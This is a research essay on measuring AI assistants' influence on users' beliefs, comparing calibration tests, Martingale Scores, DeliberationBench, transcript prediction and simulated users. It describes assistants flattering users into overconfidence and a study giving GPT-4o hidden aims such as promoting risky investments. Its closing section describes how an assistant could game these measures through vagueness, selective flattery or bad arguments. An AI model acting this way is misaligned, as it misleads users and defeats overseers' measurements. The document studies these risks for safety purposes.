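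Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem, because loneliness or the start of an illness could lead someone both to use an assistant heavily and to lose touch with reality. Adjusting for distress helps only if people mention it in their chats, and distress can result from the conversations as well as lead to them.

Ordinary overconfidence is even harder to find in a transcript. Nadia's chat about Lake Baikal would look the same whether she ended up 75% or 95% sure. Under the scheme used for Claude's conversations, it would probably be rated "none" either way, because the assistant was right. Few people would notice the four-point rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found after flattery, and fewer would mention it in a chat. A low rate of severe distortion is therefore very weak evidence of how many users are slightly too sure of what an assistant has told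 them.

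## Candidate measures of harm to users' beliefs at scale

Since ordinary overconfidence rarely shows in conversation logs, finding it takes other measures. The table compares the main candidates. (A deliberative poll, in the seventh row, surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue in organised groups.)

| Measure | What it needs | Failure it can detect | How it can mislead |
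|---|---|---|---|
| Excess movement | Repeated probabilities from many users, and an estimate of noise | Volatility, or too little movement | Careless answers look like volatility, and a user who ignores all evidence passes |
| Martingale Score, applied to users | Probabilities before and after a chat, on many different questions | Entrenchment | Noise hides entrenchment, and correcting a poor starting view looks like bias |
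| Calibration against a no-AI control | Probabilities, known outcomes and random assignment | Overconfidence or underconfidence caused by the AI | Misses volatility, and doesn't apply to matters of opinion |
| Shift toward truth minus shift toward falsehood | Claims with known answers, and an AI that argues for true and false ones | Giving way to any fluent argument | The result depends on the scale |
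| Classifier rates from logs | Conversation text and a well-tested classifier | Flattery and severe distortion in the assistant's replies | A few false alarms can outnumber rare cases, and there is no comparison without AI |
| Diversity of views | Opinions or messages from many users over time | Users drifting towards the same views | People also agree more when they all learn the truth |
| Match with deliberative polls | Opinions before and after a chat, and a poll on the same proposals | An AI that moves average opinion in an unusual direction | Averages hide what happens to individuals |
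| Belief change predicted from transcripts | Conversation text and starting beliefs | Large shifts, without a second survey | Individual predictions are rough, and the averages are biased |
| Simulated users | A language model that plays the user | Problems before release | Simulated users don't change their minds as people do |

Jones and colleagues predicted before their experiments that an AI would have a "truth advantage", persuading people more often when it argued for a true claim. Whether an experiment finds this advantage can depend on the scale used to measure persuasion. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude moved people 12 points towards correct answers and 15 points towards wrong ones, a truth advantage of −3 points. But 70% of people working alone were already right, so Claude had much more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. As a share of the people it could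 have moved, Claude won over a net 41% or so of those who would have been wrong and 22% of those who would have been right, a truth advantage of +19 points. Using claims that people consider about 50% likely avoids most of this problem.

Researchers can measure diversity in the assistant's answers or in the users' opinions. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025) scores the range of viewpoints in models' answers, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a possible 1. Narrow answers might narrow what users think, but the score doesn't show whether they do. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) proposes a measure of "opinion mixing", which compares the order of people's opinions, from most opposed to most in favour, before and after a discussion. The order would stay the same if an assistant made everyone 10 points more favourable to a policy, but it would change if the assistant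 made half the supporters and half the opponents switch sides, even if the spread of opinion stayed the same. The measure doesn't show whether people had good reason to change their minds.

A simpler approach is to count the people whose beliefs change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts how many participants strengthen a belief, and how many cross the midpoint of a 0–100 scale to the side the AI favours. It compares their odds of doing so with those of people who read static cards without an AI. The comparison group is valuable, but the counts ignore how far each person moved, so a change from 51 to 49 counts as crossing the midpoint while a fall from 95 to 55 does not.

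### DeliberationBench

For political opinions, where calibration can't be measured, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of a process many people consider a good way to change one's mind.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and others were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy.

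They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with the model, and rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. On average, the topic discussions lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

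For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the AI chats with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction for proposals on both American policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26). But that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a relationship would have been harder to detect.

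Disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of opinions, rose by about 0.1 points after the chats, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was not significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but not in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this, but didn't test it. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot did bring people with opposite leanings closer together, but on economic decisions rather than party politics.

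The six models influenced opinions in much the same way, even though participants rated the conversations very differently. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. User satisfaction would therefore have been a poor measure of influence.

### Whether the polls are a fair standard

The standard is attractive because people can agree on a fair process without agreeing on which opinions it should lead to. For example, a conservative and a socialist may both accept that hearing the other side and questioning experts is a good way to form a view on taxes.

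But even a fair process can change some people's minds for bad reasons. Participants may defer to a confident neighbour or want to seem reasonable in front of the group. Someone also has to choose the briefing materials and experts, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that the benchmark assumes people change their minds mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion. It also assumes that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way. Running two polls on the same proposals would test the second assumption and show how closely any AI could be expected to match the benchmark.

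A match in averages is also weak evidence of how individual users' views changed. Suppose a poll raises average support for a carbon tax from 5.0 to 5.5. A chatbot that moves half its users up by 3 points and the other half down by 2 has the same average effect, even though it has pushed their views further apart.

Flattery alone could produce a match. If most people already support a proposal, an assistant that strengthens everyone's existing view will raise average support, and a poll may also raise it. Hewitt and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since the relationship also held among people who started with similar attitudes.

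A mismatch isn't always bad, either. An assistant with newer facts than a 2019 poll might rightly move people in the opposite direction from the poll. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much. The polls are therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a standard of rationality. If an assistant regularly moved people against the polls, someone should find out why, but an assistant that moves people in the same direction as the polls could still be making them overconfident. Kroner Dale and colleagues likewise treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, and don't claim that a perfect correlation is ideal.

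### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Surveys are expensive and interrupt people, so it would help if a model could read a conversation and estimate how much the user's belief had changed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was either benign or harmful, such as promoting risky investments. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

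Four models then predicted each participant's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, and the typical (root-mean-square) error was 20 to 22 points. Since the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, predicting the average change for every participant would have been almost as accurate.

Even these correlations may have little to do with the conversations. If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points both before and after, changes this large would have a correlation of −0.37 with the starting rating, because high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. Predictions based only on the starting rating could therefore do nearly as well as those of the weakest of the four models. To show that transcripts are useful, researchers need to report how much they improve on predictions from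 the starting rating.

Averaging over millions of users would cancel out random errors in the predictions, but not bias. GPT-4o's predicted changes were too low by 1.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1's were too high by 2.8. For comparison, the effect of flattery on certainty in the study by Rathje and colleagues was only 4 points. Comparing two assistants removes the bias only if it is the same for both, and the quality of the predictions varied with what the AI was doing. Predictions were worst when the AI tailored its advice to the user in pursuit of a benign hidden aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. Newer models may predict better than these four, the newest of which dates from 2025.

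Existing tools for detecting manipulative language did much worse. Shen and colleagues compared nine scores from these tools with the size of the belief change, and only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was reliably related to it (correlation 0.14). A company that reduced language flagged as manipulative would therefore have little evidence that it had reduced its influence on beliefs.

Ordinary logs also lack the starting ratings that the four models received. A Martingale Score calculated from predicted beliefs would partly reflect the predicting model's assumptions about how people behave. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published 3,080 conversations from the four-week Italian study in *Talk2AI*, along with participants' reports of opinion change. Researchers could use these data to test predictions over a longer period.

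### Simulated users

Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to run their benchmark on simulated users whenever a company releases a model, and to recruit people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would be much cheaper, but ordinary language models are poor substitutes for people.

Moore and colleagues recorded people's beliefs after each message from an AI, and also had language models play the person being persuaded. Another model rated how human the resulting conversations and belief reports looked, giving real people an average of 80 out of 100 and ordinary simulated users about 65. The simulated users changed their beliefs more when the persuader just restated its position every turn than when GPT-5 gave them arguments. One simulated user's belief about internet censorship moved 89 points in response to repetition and less than a point in response to arguments. In a contest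 among six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came first with one type of ordinary simulated user and second with another. A company that used these simulated users to choose the less persuasive of two assistants could easily choose the wrong one.

The researchers also built a simulated user that keeps track of a network of related beliefs and updates it by fixed rules. It scored 81 for human likeness, and the repetitive persuader ranked last when tested on it. Although this simulated user seemed more human than the ordinary ones, it was not much better at predicting what people would believe. When its final beliefs were compared with those of real people who had started from similar views, its average error was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary simulated users.

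In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used six language models to simulate 391 British participants, who rated their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. When the models were given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six got the average final opinion about right, but they made sizeable errors about individuals. When they had to guess the starting opinion from the person's demographics and personality, all six failed. Errors can also build up in a long simulation, because each round starts from the previous round's simulated opinions. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

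The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people, but by less each time. That would distort excess movement, because movement adds up squared changes. A single change of 40 points contributes 0.16, while four changes of 10 points contribute 0.04 in total.

Some simulated users are too well informed to be misled. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with model-written ones in 1,777 real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator running on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to believe. This simulator would be hard to flatter into a false belief, so a test that relied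 on it could make a sycophantic assistant look harmless. Simulators running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall.

In other settings, simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that customer-service AIs completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers but up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered information and never got frustrated. *Can LLMs deliberate?* found that human groups' views draw closer during deliberation, while the views of groups of language models spread out. A simulated version of DeliberationBench would therefore be least trustworthy for measuring disagreement, where the AI chats differed most from the polls.

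### Belief offloading

Some changes in belief could pass all the tests based on probabilities. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes people who take a view from an AI without working through it themselves. Under its definition, full belief offloading requires that a person holds the belief because of what the AI wrote, reasons or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it afterwards. Endorsing a policy mainly because an AI endorsed it is offloading, while asking the AI to collect the arguments and then making up one's own mind is only delegation.

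Suppose Nadia copies the answers of an assistant that is right 80% of the time. She starts at 50% on many claims, half of which are true, and reports 80% when the assistant says "true" and 20% when it says "false". Her movement and her uncertainty reduction are both 0.09 per claim, her average change is zero, and she is perfectly calibrated. These figures would be the same whether she understood the reasons for every answer or for none.

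Researchers may also measure the wrong belief. In one of Guingrich and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help wording a message to a romantic partner about the partner's behaviour. The AI helps, but also suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. The user starts an argument, and the idea that the partner doesn't respect them influences later decisions about the relationship. A researcher asking the user for probabilities before the chat would probably not have thought to ask whether the partner respected them.

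Guingrich and colleagues define offloading and give examples, but they don't measure how often it happens. It is also unclear how offloading differs from ordinary trust. They argue that an AI differs from a human source because it puts together a view that the user would not have reached alone, but a doctor or a newspaper columnist can do that too. It isn't irrational to take someone's word for a fact, as most people who know how much water Lake Baikal holds have done.

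People who don't know the reasons for a belief can't tell when those reasons no longer apply. One could test for this by asking an AI assistant's users to respond to a bad argument a week after it answered their question. For example, users who learned that Lake Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes could be told that the Great Lakes must hold more because they cover a larger area. Users who had understood that Baikal is much deeper could reject this argument, while those who had only copied the answer might accept it. The test would need a control group that looked up the answer without AI, because people who look things up themselves also forget their reasons.

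### A workable study

A study could combine calibration, the trajectory tests and a no-AI control. The researchers would write about 400 yes-or-no questions on events due within two months, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates. Each participant would answer ten of them, in four steps:

1. Everyone gives a probability for each question. Two of the ten appear again several minutes later, after unrelated tasks.
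2. A random half of the participants discuss each question with an ordinary assistant for five minutes. The others spend the same time on it with any source except AI, including a search engine without AI summaries.
3. Everyone gives a new probability straight afterwards and again a week later. In each group, a random half also report in the middle of the five minutes.
4. When the events have happened or failed to happen, the researchers compare the groups' Brier scores, calibration and belief trajectories.

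The duplicate questions measure noise. If the differences between people's two answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 14 points, the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 10, because each difference includes the noise from both answers. This estimate will be too low if people remember their first answer. The researchers can then subtract the excess movement that noise creates.

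They can also correct the Martingale Score. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) describes a correction that requires only the size of the error in the starting measurement. Applied to changes in belief, it becomes

corrected slope = (1 + observed slope) × V / (V − noise variance) − 1

where V is the variance of the reported starting beliefs. In the earlier example of users whose entrenchment was hidden by noise, the observed slope was −0.02, V was 0.09 and the noise variance was 0.01. The formula gives 0.98 × 0.09/0.08 − 1, or about 0.10, which was the true slope. The choice of correction matters, since *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) shows that one existing method can produce a spurious result when the data need no correction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) has already applied both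 trajectory measures, with corrections for noise, to AI agents.

Known outcomes also let researchers calculate what the slope should have been, which solves the problem of bad starting views. Suppose events that participants initially call 80% likely happen 70% of the time, and those they call 20% likely happen 30% of the time. To end up calibrated, people who start at 80% should come down by 10 points on average, and those who start at 20% should go up by 10. That is a slope of −20/60, or −0.33. If the slope is −0.10 with AI and −0.02 without, both groups have stuck too closely to their first views, but the AI has helped, because −0.10 is closer to −0.33. Comparing each slope with zero would wrongly suggest that the AI did harm, because −0.10 is further from zero.

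This benchmark would be imprecise, because its uncertainty depends on the number of questions rather than the number of people. If the average starting belief varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the benchmark would be uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, even with 400 questions. The comparison between the two groups would be much more precise than the comparison of either group with the ideal.

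Forecasts are also an imperfect substitute for what people discuss with assistants. Few users' pride depends much on being right about next month's interest rate, so a good result on forecasts wouldn't show that the assistant is harmless when someone asks whether their family has treated them badly.

### How many people it would take

Suppose changes in belief have a standard deviation of 0.20 and starting beliefs have one of 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between the two groups' slopes, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

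n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 / 0.30)² / d² ≈ 7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 17,000 people per group, and detecting one of 0.08 takes about 1,100. With a difference of 0.02, the AI widens the gap between people who start at 80% and people who start at 20% by only 1.2 points. With a difference of 0.08, the gap widens by 4.8 points.

These sample sizes assume one question per person. Asking each person ten questions would reduce them, but by less than a factor of ten, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If ten answers from one person provided as much information as five independent ones, detecting the smaller difference would require about 3,500 people per group. The noise in the example above would shrink the observable difference by a ninth, so the sample would have to be about a quarter larger.

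Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their persuasion experiments, so even the largest of these studies is feasible. But it would be the wrong way to look for delusional spirals, because if one user in 10,000 had one, a group of 17,000 would contain only about two cases. Finding harms that rare still requires running classifiers on logs, despite the classifiers' errors.

### Privacy and the effect of asking

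Estimating beliefs from transcripts requires a person or a program to read them, and could create a database of what millions of people think about their marriages, health and politics, including views they never stated. Moore and colleagues warn that the same measurements and simulated users could help people develop more effective ways to manipulate others.

The trajectory tests need much less information. To calculate a Martingale Score, a company needs only five totals over all users: the number of reports, the sum of the starting beliefs, the sum of the changes, the sum of the squared starting beliefs, and the sum of each starting belief times its change. Users' devices could contribute to these totals without sending any conversation text, and the company could add a little random noise so that nobody could work out one person's answers. Measuring calibration also requires knowing which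 statement each probability was about, so it is better done only with volunteers.

In a panel of volunteers, stating a probability before a chat may change how people respond to the chat. The study above could check for this by leaving out the starting question for a random quarter of the items. If final answers on those items differed from final answers on the others, the results might not apply to ordinary users.

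In a live product, many users would also ignore the question. If the people most absorbed in their conversations were the least likely to answer, the average would look reassuring because their answers were missing.

### Training against the measure

A developer that can measure harm to beliefs will be tempted to train its models to score well, and the easiest way to score well on the trajectory tests is to change nobody's mind. If an assistant answers every question so vaguely that users don't change their beliefs at all, their excess movement and Martingale Score are both zero, the same as for perfect Bayesians. Kroner Dale and colleagues raise a similar worry, that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged could lead the models to stop people from changing their minds even when people want to.

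Some rules based on accuracy have the same weakness. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI system should not, on average, increase the error in the factual beliefs that shape people's preferences. The vague assistant would meet this standard unless the developer also had to show that users' beliefs became more accurate than those of people without AI.

An assistant could game other measures in other ways. It could keep the average slope at zero by flattering some users and contradicting others. An assistant trained to match deliberative polls could learn their results and push people toward them with bad arguments. One trained on simulated users could learn to repeat itself. Even training for better Brier scores, which reward honest probabilities, could encourage belief offloading, because an accurate assistant can improve its users' scores just by getting them to copy it.

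Developers can reduce these risks by training on one measure and judging the result by another. For a model's own reasoning, *Martingale Score* suggests training the model to lower its Martingale score, then checking whether its forecasts also have better Brier scores. For users, the check would be a new experiment with a no-AI control, on questions not used in training. If the slope had moved towards zero but users were no more accurate than before, the assistant might only have learned to avoid influencing their beliefs.
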